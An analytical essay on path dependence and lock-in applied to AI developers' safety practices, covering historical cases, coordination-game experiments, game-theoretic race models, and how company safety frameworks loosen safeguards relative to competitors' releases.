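Only third-degree path dependence contradicts the standard economic view that people who pursue their own interests will remove avoidable waste. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that it was very unlikely and that nobody had demonstrated a real case.

Their main reason was that somebody can usually make money by correcting a bad outcome. Arthur had described a market in which technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Every newcomer chooses A because it is better at the time. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next user, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it.

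Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that a company owning B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. With these numbers, discounts totalling 63 would win over the first 20 users, after which B would need none. If the company charged later users the full value of B's advantage, it would recover its money by the 41st user. If it waited until A had 90 users, the discounts would rise to about 380.

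### What survives of the argument

QWERTY is a reasonable example of early events deciding a lasting outcome, as David claimed, but a poor example of a large avoidable loss. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with the role of typing schools. They argued that manufacturers could have offered training on other keyboards, but gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. However, their claim that switching now would cost more than it gained seems to hold up.

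The defence that somebody will profit from correcting a mistake also assumes that they know about it. David had argued that lock-in could happen before anyone knew how the options would turn out, and railway builders had this problem. The engineer George Stephenson used a track gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches because an earlier mining tramway had used it, and over half of the world's railways now have the same gauge. A rival team competing for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, one of Stephenson's most influential contracts, proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers today would prefer a wider track, but they don't think the gain would justify the cost of conversion.

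The larger waste came from having several gauges. North America had six in widespread use by the 1870s, and its railways agreed on one fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew. Spain has kept its own gauge because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion. Railway companies in both places could see the advantage of a common gauge, but by the time it became clear, Spain's network was already large and expensive to convert.

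Britain's coal wagons come closer to the avoidable waste that Liebowitz and Margolis thought unlikely. British railways used small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The economic historian Van Vleck defended them as a sensible way to make small deliveries. But Scott, another historian, found that few customers benefited from small deliveries, and calculated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. Society as a whole would have earned about 24 percent a year on the investment.

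Two obstacles kept the old wagons in use. The mines owned many of them, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay the owners heavy compensation. Replacing a few wagons at a time would also have saved the railways little, because most of the savings depended on replacing a large proportion of them. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. Puffert thinks the case may count as third-degree path dependence, but Scott did not work out the cost of changing the regulations earlier.

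The market remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe is weaker for release practices than for keyboards. The owner of a better keyboard can sell it at a loss at first and profit later. Nobody owns the practice of testing a model for three months before release, so a developer that spends money to establish it cannot charge others for adopting it. Much of the benefit of preventing an accident also goes to people who are not the developer's customers. However, a handful of frontier developers can negotiate with one another far more easily than thousands of typists and offices could.

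Luck and quality are also hard to tell apart in historical cases. Arthur suggested that the VHS video format beat Sony's Betamax because rental shops stocked more films for whichever format had more users. Cusumano and colleagues later showed that rental shops did this, but only after VHS had a strong lead. They still thought feedback had helped VHS earlier, because manufacturers and distributors backed it when they saw others doing so. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that VHS won because it gave customers what they wanted, whereas early Betamax cassettes were too short to record a full American football game. Both explanations fit what happened, and because the market tipped only once, nobody can test whether Betamax would have won with longer cassettes.

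### Giving groups different histories

Romero ran the same situation many times in an experiment with 128 students at Purdue University, who played in fixed groups of four for 60 rounds. Each round, they played the minimum-effort game from Romero's model, in which high effort pays off only if everyone chooses it. When the cost of effort was 0.5, a player who chose high effort earned $3 if everyone else did too and lost $1.50 otherwise. Low effort earned 75 cents whatever the others chose. The players could not talk, and after each round they learned only whether the whole group had chosen high effort.

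For half of the 32 groups, the cost started just below zero, rose gradually to just above 1 and then fell again. For the other half, it started high, fell and then rose. Every group therefore faced a cost of 0.5 for three rounds as the cost rose and three rounds as it fell, with the same payoffs both times.

| What had happened before the cost reached 0.5 | Rounds in which the whole group chose high effort |
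|---|---|
| Cost started low and rose | 85% |
| Same groups later, after the cost had peaked and fallen | 56% |
| Cost started high and fell | 13% |
| Same groups later, after the cost had bottomed out and risen | 69% |

The difference between 85% and 13% is strong evidence of hysteresis, since groups drawn from the same pool of students played the same game. The rise from 13% to 69% is more useful to anyone trying to change a practice, because a temporary cut in the cost moved most groups to high effort and they kept it up after the cost returned to 0.5. These figures come from the 2011 working paper; Romero published the study in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in 2015.

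The 56% is harder to explain with a simple model of hysteresis. In such a model, a group that has fallen into low effort should behave the same whatever it did earlier, so groups should have managed about 13% as the cost fell from its highest level, in both halves of the experiment. The groups that had already worked together successfully did much better, perhaps because they remembered that their partners could be trusted. Many players in these groups were also slow to give up on high effort. At a cost of 0.99, 66% still chose it, though it could gain them four cents and lose them more than four dollars.

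Two experiments from 2006, which Romero reviews, support the idea that a temporary change can have lasting effects. Brandts and Cooper paid bonuses to groups that had settled into low effort. Effort rose, and it stayed above its earlier level after the bonuses ended. Weber varied group size instead of payoffs. Groups that began with 12 members never coordinated on high effort, but some that began small and gradually grew to 12 did. A demanding practice may therefore be more likely to take hold if a few companies establish it first and others join later.

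Macroeconomists have applied the same reasoning to whole economies. *Coordinating Business Cycles* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) models firms that want to produce more when other firms do. In this model, a large but temporary shock can end this coordination and leave the economy in a nearly permanent recession.

### How much the first round matters

The best-known evidence that early events matter comes from a 1991 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. Players chose an effort level, and their pay depended on the median choice in their group. Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004), in *Within-team competition in the minimum effort coordination game*, report that every group quickly settled on the median of its first round. A group that started at a middle effort level stayed there, although all its members would have earned more if everyone had chosen the highest level.

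A year earlier, the same researchers had found a different result when pay depended on the lowest effort in the group. All seven large groups quickly fell to the worst outcome. A group's history made no difference to where it ended up, because one cautious player was enough to lower the result for everyone. If release practices depend on the least careful developer in this way, a promising start may not help much.

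The 1991 result also has a weakness as evidence of lock-in. Each group's own choices determined its first-round result, so a group of cautious people would tend to start low and stay low even if the first round had no influence on later ones. In *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past*, Al-Ubaydli separated the effect of precedent from the effect of the group's caution by setting the precedent at random.

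Players in this experiment chose between a safe option and a risky one that paid more if most of the group chose it. In some sessions, four of the seven players were computers that all made the same choice, picked at random. The computers left after two rounds, and the three human players played one more round together. All nine groups whose computers had chosen the risky option stayed at the better outcome. Of the ten groups whose computers had chosen the safe option, seven switched to the better outcome immediately.

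A bad precedent therefore reduced the chance of the good outcome by 30 percentage points. In the sessions without computers, where groups created their own precedents, all six groups with a good precedent kept it and all six with a bad one stayed stuck in it. From those sessions alone, the effect of precedent would appear to be 100 percentage points.

Differences between people seem to explain part of the gap, since players who chose the safe option in the first round were also more risk-averse in a separate lottery test. But Al-Ubaydli's experiment had few groups, and the 30-point effect is only borderline significant (p = 0.08). The computers may also have made the bad precedent easy to ignore, because going along with four computers gives players much less reason to be discouraged about one another than failing to cooperate for two rounds.

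Evidence about AI companies has the same problem. Nobody has assigned safety practices to developers at random, so the industry's history will tend to make precedent look more powerful than it is.

### Groups that found the better option

Network effects do not reliably trap groups that start with a worse option. In 2009 Hossain and Morgan published an experiment in which four traders, two on each side of a market, chose between two trading platforms. Each trader wanted to be on the same platform as the other side. Even when the worse platform had a monopoly for the first five rounds, nearly everyone moved to the better one soon after it opened.

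In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students and got the same result with the original payoffs. In the last of three sets of rounds, the groups coordinated on the better platform more than 90 percent of the time. In one version of the game, each trader earned 9 after fees if everyone used the better platform and 7 if everyone used the worse one. The researchers then changed only the payoff for a trader who was alone on their side of the worse platform, with both trading partners there, raising it from 8 to 19.

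In theory this should have made no difference, because each player's best response to any given choices by the others stayed the same. But the better platform's share fell below 30% for the last ten rounds of the set. The players seem to have learned from rewards instead of calculating, so those who had once made a large profit on the worse platform were more likely to return to it. An early monopoly for the worse platform also had a lasting effect, reducing the chance that a player chose the better one by about 10 percentage points.

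These groups were not locked in, though. With the higher payoff, 27 percent of players changed platform from one round to the next in the final set, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland say these are not QWERTY outcomes, because the groups never settled on the inferior platform. If some AI developers occasionally make a fortune by releasing a model while their rivals hold back, the industry could likewise never settle on a restrictive practice, which is a different problem from being stuck in a permissive one.

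Good habits may also carry over to new situations more reliably than bad ones. Devetag (2001), in *Precedent Transfer in Coordination Games*, had groups of seven play an easier game before the minimum-effort game. Players chose a number from 1 to 7, and higher numbers paid more, but only if enough people chose them. Choosing 4, for example, required four people, so one hesitant player could not spoil it for the rest. Most groups that reached the best outcome in this game then reached good outcomes in the minimum-effort game. When groups played the games in the opposite order, poor results carried over in only about half of the groups.

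Simply restarting the game can help. Fatas and colleagues had 72 students in Valencia play ten rounds in groups of four, then surprised them with another ten. In the ordinary minimum-effort game, effort rose after the restart, although the group and the payoffs had not changed. But even in a version that refunded wasted effort, so that choosing the maximum carried no risk, only two of the six groups ever reached the best outcome, and in three of the others a single player prevented it.

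### From students to companies

Laboratory groups resemble the AI industry in size. Most of these experiments used groups of three to twelve, and the number of frontier developers is in the same range.

Companies differ from Romero's students in ways that could make them either more or less likely to get stuck. The students earned about $12.50 each for 45 minutes and could change their effort with a click. Companies take months to change a practice, so they will probably be slower to leave a bad one. But companies can talk to one another, which the students could not. Fatas and colleagues list communication among the factors that have improved coordination in experiments, along with smaller groups, more repetitions and letting people choose in turn instead of all at once. Developers announce their releases and policies publicly and one after another, so they have several advantages that participants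 in experiments usually lack.

Some real workplaces have the kind of dependence these games assume. Fatas and colleagues cite a study of Continental Airlines in the 1990s, where flights arrived on time only if several groups of employees all did their jobs, and another of steel plants, where one poor performer could hold up a production line. These cases make the minimum-effort game a plausible description of work inside a company, but they are weaker evidence about rival companies, which don't share an employer who can pay them all a bonus.

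Most importantly, the players in these games want the same outcome. Whenever the cost is between 0 and 1, every member of Romero's groups does better if all choose high effort, and the only difficulty is trusting the others to do so. Frontier developers may disagree about whether a restrictive practice would be better, and some may lose from it even if everyone joins. Temporary incentives like those of Romero and of Brandts and Cooper helped groups reach an outcome that everyone already preferred. They are much less likely to have a lasting effect on a developer that prefers the present arrangement, because it would return to its old practice once the incentive ended.

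In all of these studies except one framed as a race to build AI, the players also knew exactly what each outcome would pay. Developers have to estimate what a delay would cost and how likely an accident is. The learning that Heggedal and Helland observed is a particular concern here, because a developer sees the revenue from a fast release within weeks, while harm from it may take much longer to appear and much of it may fall on other people.

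## Competition between developers

The players in Romero's experiment had no reason to hold back if everyone else was making an effort. A company, by contrast, may have a reason to rush a release even when its rivals are waiting, because that can be when a fast release is most profitable. Whether competition can lock in a practice depends largely on how much a developer gains by being the only one to rush.

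### The payoff from being alone

Suppose there are only two developers, and each chooses a restrictive or a permissive practice. The table shows what one of them earns.

| This developer's practice | Rival is restrictive | Rival is permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 4 | 1 |
| Permissive | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Each developer earns 4 if both are restrictive and 2 if both are permissive, so both prefer shared restraint. If only one is restrictive, it loses business to its rival and earns 1.

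If a lone permissive developer earns 5, each developer does better by being permissive, whether the other is permissive (2 rather than 1) or not (5 rather than 4). This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only stable outcome is for both to be permissive, and the developers end up there wherever they start. The practice therefore lasts as long as the payoffs do, regardless of history.

If a lone permissive developer earns only 3, each developer does best by matching its rival, so the outcome is stable when both are restrictive or both are permissive. A developer that expects its rival to be restrictive with probability p earns an average of 4p + 1(1 − p) from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from permissiveness. These are equal at the tipping point, where p is one half. As the payoff for being the only permissive developer rises, a developer must be surer that its rival will be restrictive before restraint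 is the better choice. It must be 67% sure when that payoff is 3.5 and 91% sure when it is 3.9. Above 4, the restrictive outcome is no longer stable.

Values between 4 and 5 give feedback too weak to lock anything in. At 4.5, being permissive gains a developer 0.5 if its rival is restrictive and 1 if its rival is permissive. A permissive rival therefore makes being permissive more attractive, but it is the better choice whatever the rival does. At exactly 5, the gain is 1 in both cases, so there is no feedback.

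### What moves the payoff

A lone permissive developer earns less if its speed advantage is small. Skipping three months of tests brings in little extra revenue when customers take longer than that to switch suppliers.

Legal liability works differently, because it usually applies to every permissive developer and so lowers both payoffs in the bottom row. If those payoffs are 5 and 2, an expected penalty of 0.9 leaves both developers permissive, while one of 1.1 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. No penalty produces two stable outcomes, and the developers become permissive again if the law lapses. If the payoffs are 3 and 2, a penalty of 1.1 also makes both developers restrictive, but they stay that way after it ends, because restraint yields 4 against a restrictive rival and being permissive yields only 3.

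Customer demand can create a second stable outcome. Customers can leave a permissive developer only if a careful one exists. Their disapproval therefore greatly reduces the payoff to a lone permissive developer, perhaps from 5 to 3, but has little effect on two permissive developers who share the market.

Liability and customer demand both depend on detection. If a lone permissive developer has a payoff of 5 and would lose 4 if caught, a 50% chance of being caught lowers its expected payoff to 3. A 20% chance lowers it only to 4.2, which is still higher than the payoff from caution.

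### A race for a prize

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, combine several of these influences in a model of a race to dominate some area of AI. The race takes W rounds of work. Safe developers pay a cost c in each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid this cost and move at a higher speed s, finishing in W/s rounds. Each round brings in revenue b, which two competing developers share in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, or half of it in a tie. Developers that are always unsafe may be caught in any round and lose that round's revenue, and with probability p a disaster destroys everything they have earned.

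The model has 100 developers who compete in pairs. They tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something else at random. Han and colleagues count safe conduct as spreading if one safe developer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than one unsafe developer is to convert a safe one.

In a short race the prize matters far more than the revenue along the way. Developers then earn more on average if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

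p > 1 − 1/s

but safe conduct spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. The unsafe developer's total is three times as large. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, unsafe conduct takes over even though everyone would earn more if all developers were safe.

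The same payoffs determine when both practices are stable. A safe population can resist a lone unsafe developer if the risk p is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 67% in this example. An unsafe population can resist a lone safe developer at almost any risk, because the safe one never wins the prize. Above 67%, the outcome therefore depends on how many developers are safe at the start. The share needed to tip the population towards safety is 82% when the risk is 70%, and falls to 18% when the risk is 90%. Below 67%, only unsafe conduct is stable, so rivalry keeps developers unsafe whatever they did before. A short race can therefore lock in a practice only if a developer that cuts corners will probably lose everything by doing so.

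Safe conduct can persist at lower levels of risk when unsafe developers have a smaller speed advantage. If they are only 1.1 times as fast as safe developers, both practices are stable above a risk of 55%. More competitors make safe conduct harder to establish, because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. With five teams in each race and unsafe teams 1.5 times as fast, safe conduct spreads only if the risk exceeds 94%.

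### Developers that are safe only while rivals are

Some developers in the model start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. In a short race, these developers don't change the thresholds, because an unsafe rival keeps its first-round lead and wins the prize.

Conditionally safe developers matter much more in a long race, where revenue counts for more than a distant prize. Han and colleagues use a revenue of 4 per round and a safety cost of 1, and assume that unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If nobody detects unsafe conduct, developers that are always safe spread only when the disaster risk is above 64%. Conditionally safe developers spread when it is above 25%, because an unsafe rival can take advantage of them for only one round.

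The 25% figure is too optimistic, though, because in the model's payoffs a conditionally safe developer that copies an unsafe rival for the rest of the race faces no disaster risk of its own. If it faced the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 50%. Han and colleagues also get 50% in a version where a disaster destroys both developers' earnings. That is also the level above which developers earn more if everyone is safe, so conditional restraint would then spread exactly when developers benefit from it.

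In the original version, safe behavior also spreads at risks between 25% and 50%, where developers would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in long races, so a restrictive practice could also be a mistake.

Detecting unsafe developers has a large effect in a long race. If they have a 50% chance of being caught in each round, developers that are always safe spread no matter how low the risk of disaster is. Detection hardly matters in a short race, because a developer that is caught loses one round's revenue but can still win the prize. A regulator that could keep an unsafe product off the market would have much more effect than the one in this model.

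How often developers behave unsafely can also depend on which of them compete with one another. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the race on networks in which developers compete only with their neighbours. Arranging developers on a regular grid changed very little, but unsafe conduct became much less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. The paper suggests that regulators could therefore influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. However, these simulations had at least 100 developers, while the handful of companies at the frontier all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

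Nobody has the numbers needed to apply any of these thresholds to real companies. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, notes that regulators would need to estimate both the risk and the gain from cutting corners, and that the data for this usually don't exist early in a technology's development.

### Rivals that look ahead

Companies also try to predict how rivals will respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change their development speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

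The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, roughly the average rate of disaster if both firms race. They compare two plans. In one, both firms always race. In the other, firms that are level with each other keep pace with safety research, unless they are already too far ahead of it. A pair of plans is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its own.

- **Hazard below (1 − g)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
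- **Hazard between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** both plans are equilibria.
- **Hazard above (1 − g)α:** restraint is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

A leader that slows to the speed of safety research gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows as well, the leader also avoids a loss of (1 − g)β, so slowing is worthwhile at a lower level of risk. The range in which both plans are equilibria therefore has a width of (1 − g)β. The outcome in this range depends on expectations, and the range widens as the loss from a rival's progress grows.

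In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so both plans are equilibria when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead, racing is worth 0.345 to the leader, relative to its current profit. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival will then keep racing, but 0.370 if the rival will then slow down too, so the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

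Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which rivals see a new model only when the firm deploys it, some time after building it. A firm that abandons restraint can then gain a larger lead before rivals react. At intermediate hazards, restraint may survive only if the delay between building and deploying is short.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is less hopeful about unenforced restraint. In Gan's model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario, not estimates. If one lab adopts the slower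 pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. If the rule were removed, the labs would speed up again, because each could gain by doing so.

The two papers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how companies can respond to rivals. In Gan's model, each lab commits a fixed share of its computing power to research, so no lab can punish another for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can respond immediately. Real developers can change their plans, but only over months and with incomplete knowledge of what rivals are building, so their restraint is probably less secure than Fudenberg and Koh's main model suggests.

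### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and had them play a version of the race with money at stake. The main analysis, which appeared in July 2026, covers 338 people.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round onward, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved that chance. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

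Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The results supported neither. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions, and 64% of the time in the 10% version, which the researchers added later.

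The lack of any difference between 60% and 90% is hard to explain with simple race models. If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, both versions would have two stable outcomes, but with very different tipping points. At 60%, being safe would be the better strategy only if more than 68% of opponents were safe, whereas at 90% the threshold would be 3%.

Always choosing Safe is also less stable than this comparison implies. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win. In a nine-round game, this carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, even in the riskiest version. Fernández Domingos and Han found that, once players can respond to each other, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At the 90% risk level, the only equilibrium strategy among the four they compared was to start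 with Safe and then copy the opponent.

They then ran exploratory analyses, which they had not planned in advance. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it were about 2.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, but this effect was smaller, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 55%, and was only borderline significant once the analysis included the opponent's moves.

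Falling behind also predicted Unsafe choices when both players had just chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction, so the result is less general than the paper's title suggests. The effect of the opponent's move was also weaker (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs.

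These results are evidence of positive feedback, but not of feedback strong enough for lock-in. The regression has the same form as the earlier model of how developers respond to one another, which has two stable states only if L exceeds 4. The equivalent of L here is about 0.8, and no analysis gives a value much above 1. At that strength, if one player switches from Safe to Unsafe, the other's chance of choosing Unsafe rises by about 20 percentage points. That in turn raises the first player's chance by about four points, and the effect soon dies out. Companies with billions of dollars at stake may respond much more strongly than strangers playing for £2, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

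The first-round result is even weaker evidence about early norms. Players chose their own first moves, so the result may only reflect their temperament. Al-Ubaydli avoided this problem by setting precedents at random. The pairs also played fewer than ten rounds on average, and no newcomers joined who might have picked up an established habit.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the human results as path dependence, but the experiment shows that early choices predict later ones, not that they cause them. Seven AI models also played the race. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded differently to their opponents and to their position in the race, so the behavior of simulated companies may depend on which model plays them.

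### Competing on safety

In all these races, safety slows a developer down and attracts customers only if someone catches an unsafe rival. A more optimistic view is that developers can compete on safety, because a good record attracts cautious customers and researchers who worry about AI's dangers, and helps earn officials' trust. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

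In the two-developer table, this would raise the payoff for a lone restrictive developer from 1 to, say, 2.5. If a lone permissive developer earned 3, each developer would do better by being restrictive whatever its rival did, and early choices would not matter. If a lone permissive developer earned 5, each would do best by doing the opposite of its rival, and the market would settle with one restrictive developer and one permissive one.

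Anthropic (2026) reviewed its own attempt when it published version 3.0 of its safety framework in February. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and some companies had added filters like Anthropic's against bioweapons requests. Anthropic had also introduced its stronger safeguards alone at a reasonable cost. It is less clear why rivals followed. They may have wanted to reassure customers, expected regulation or shared Anthropic's concerns.

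Anthropic's commercial success shows that a reputation for safety doesn't have to drive customers away. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the share prospectus the company filed in October, describes its growth as huge despite a third-quarter slowdown. But customers may simply like its models, whatever they think of its reputation for safety. Mowshowitz also says the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would be odd if Anthropic thought such sacrifices would appeal to investors.

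Safety is also hard to advertise because it is hard to measure. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. If a developer can't tell how dangerous its own model is, customers have little basis for comparing its safety with that of a rival's model.

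The evidence on staff is indirect. Fudenberg and Koh mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support tools for slowing frontier AI. The letter shows that many potential hires care about safety, but not that they turn down jobs at less careful companies.

Evidence on official trust is mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so developers that moved early helped shape the rules. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus also lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business, so a reputation for safety evidently does not guarantee good relations with every part of a government.

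Anthropic also provides some of the best evidence for the race account. Earlier versions of its framework committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz similarly reads the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI.

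A company that abandons a burdensome promise has an obvious reason to blame its competitors. Even if Anthropic's explanation is sincere, we can't tell from it whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. In both versions of the table, a developer would rather that both were restrained than that both were permissive, but it will be permissive if its rival is. The difference is how it responds to a restrained rival. In the prisoner's dilemma it would still be permissive, because being permissive alone earns it 5. In the coordination game that earns it only 3, so it would be restrained too.

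The effect of competition may also differ from one practice to another. Publishing a safety framework and filtering out dangerous requests demand relatively little of a developer, and rivals copied both. A developer that pauses could lose its lead, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Competition on safety may therefore spread the less demanding practices through the industry without making any developer more willing to delay a model.

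## Safety rules that depend on what competitors release

A developer under pressure from rivals can rewrite its safety rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026, or design them from the start to loosen when a rival releases a dangerous model. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) stated or implied that they weigh a model's risk against what competitors have already released. If they act on this, one permissive release makes the next easier to justify, even for a company that keeps to its own rules.

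### Fixed and moving baselines

All six companies look at marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some baseline. A developer might ask how much easier its model makes building a biological weapon. Marginal risk is usually more practical to estimate than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and offer little evidence. But the estimate depends on what the developer thinks people would use instead. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one.

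Suppose ten developers each release one model in turn, and each model raises the existing risk by 8%. Each developer's rules allow an increase of up to 10% over the risk already present. If the risk starts at 100, it reaches 108 after the first release, 116.6 after the second and 215.9 after the tenth, so it more than doubles without anyone breaking a rule. If the rules instead allowed 10% above a fixed baseline of 100, the limit would stay at 110, and the second release would take the risk past it.

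The fixed baseline stops the second model only if its developer also counts the risk from the first. Suppose each model adds 8 points because it reaches new users, not because it is more capable than the last. A developer that compares only its own model with a world without AI finds an increase of 8 points and goes ahead. If all ten developers do this, the risk reaches 180. A fixed baseline is therefore better at catching increases in model capability than in the number of models.

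*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, reviewed developers' frameworks and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. It warns that with post-AI baselines, each model can look safe enough on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers name their baseline and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it gets too high.

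The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong, calls this problem "risk creep" in its 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. But the Forum also warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones proceed, and that companies might be unable to keep to it without standards for the whole industry. It adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a limit set in 2023 may not suit later conditions. The Forum leaves the question open. One approach it mentions is for developers to promise to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and to share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. That would prevent risk creep only as long as the baseline did not weaken.

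Relative rules can also raise standards. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for later systems. The AI companies' rules can lower standards because the comparison is often with a rival's weaker safeguards. As the brief notes, it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

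### What the companies' rules allow

The table compares four companies' provisions, in the versions that Williams and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum quote. Anthropic's provision comes from version 2.2 of its framework, which version 3.0 has since replaced.

| Developer and date | What can lead to weaker safeguards | What the developer must disclose or do | What floor remains |
|---|---|---|---|
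| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a model with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, announce the change, and share evidence that its own safeguards are still stronger | Safeguards stronger than the rival's, and no meaningful increase in overall risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Safeguards more conservative than the rival's |
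| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Nothing in the clause | Nothing in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | The threatened harm could happen without Meta's model | Nothing in the clause | Nothing in the clause |

OpenAI's provision is the most demanding. The company may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards", but must keep them "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already created a serious risk, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The two companies set similar minimum levels of protection, but OpenAI also promised to show outsiders that it exceeded its minimum.

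Google DeepMind's clause covers security against theft of model weights. Its framework describes this security as "of limited social utility" unless the whole industry adopts it. The February 2025 version also said that the company's adoption of its protocols in general "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", but Google DeepMind removed that line in September.

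Meta has no clause for relaxing safeguards, because its definition of danger already includes a comparison with other models. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies build equally dangerous models, the first one released may reach the threshold, but the second is then no longer essential to the harm. A single release could therefore keep every later model of the same ability below the threshold. However, Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

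Microsoft and Amazon say less about competitors' releases. Microsoft considers how much a model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon considers whether a model provides help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include competitors' models.

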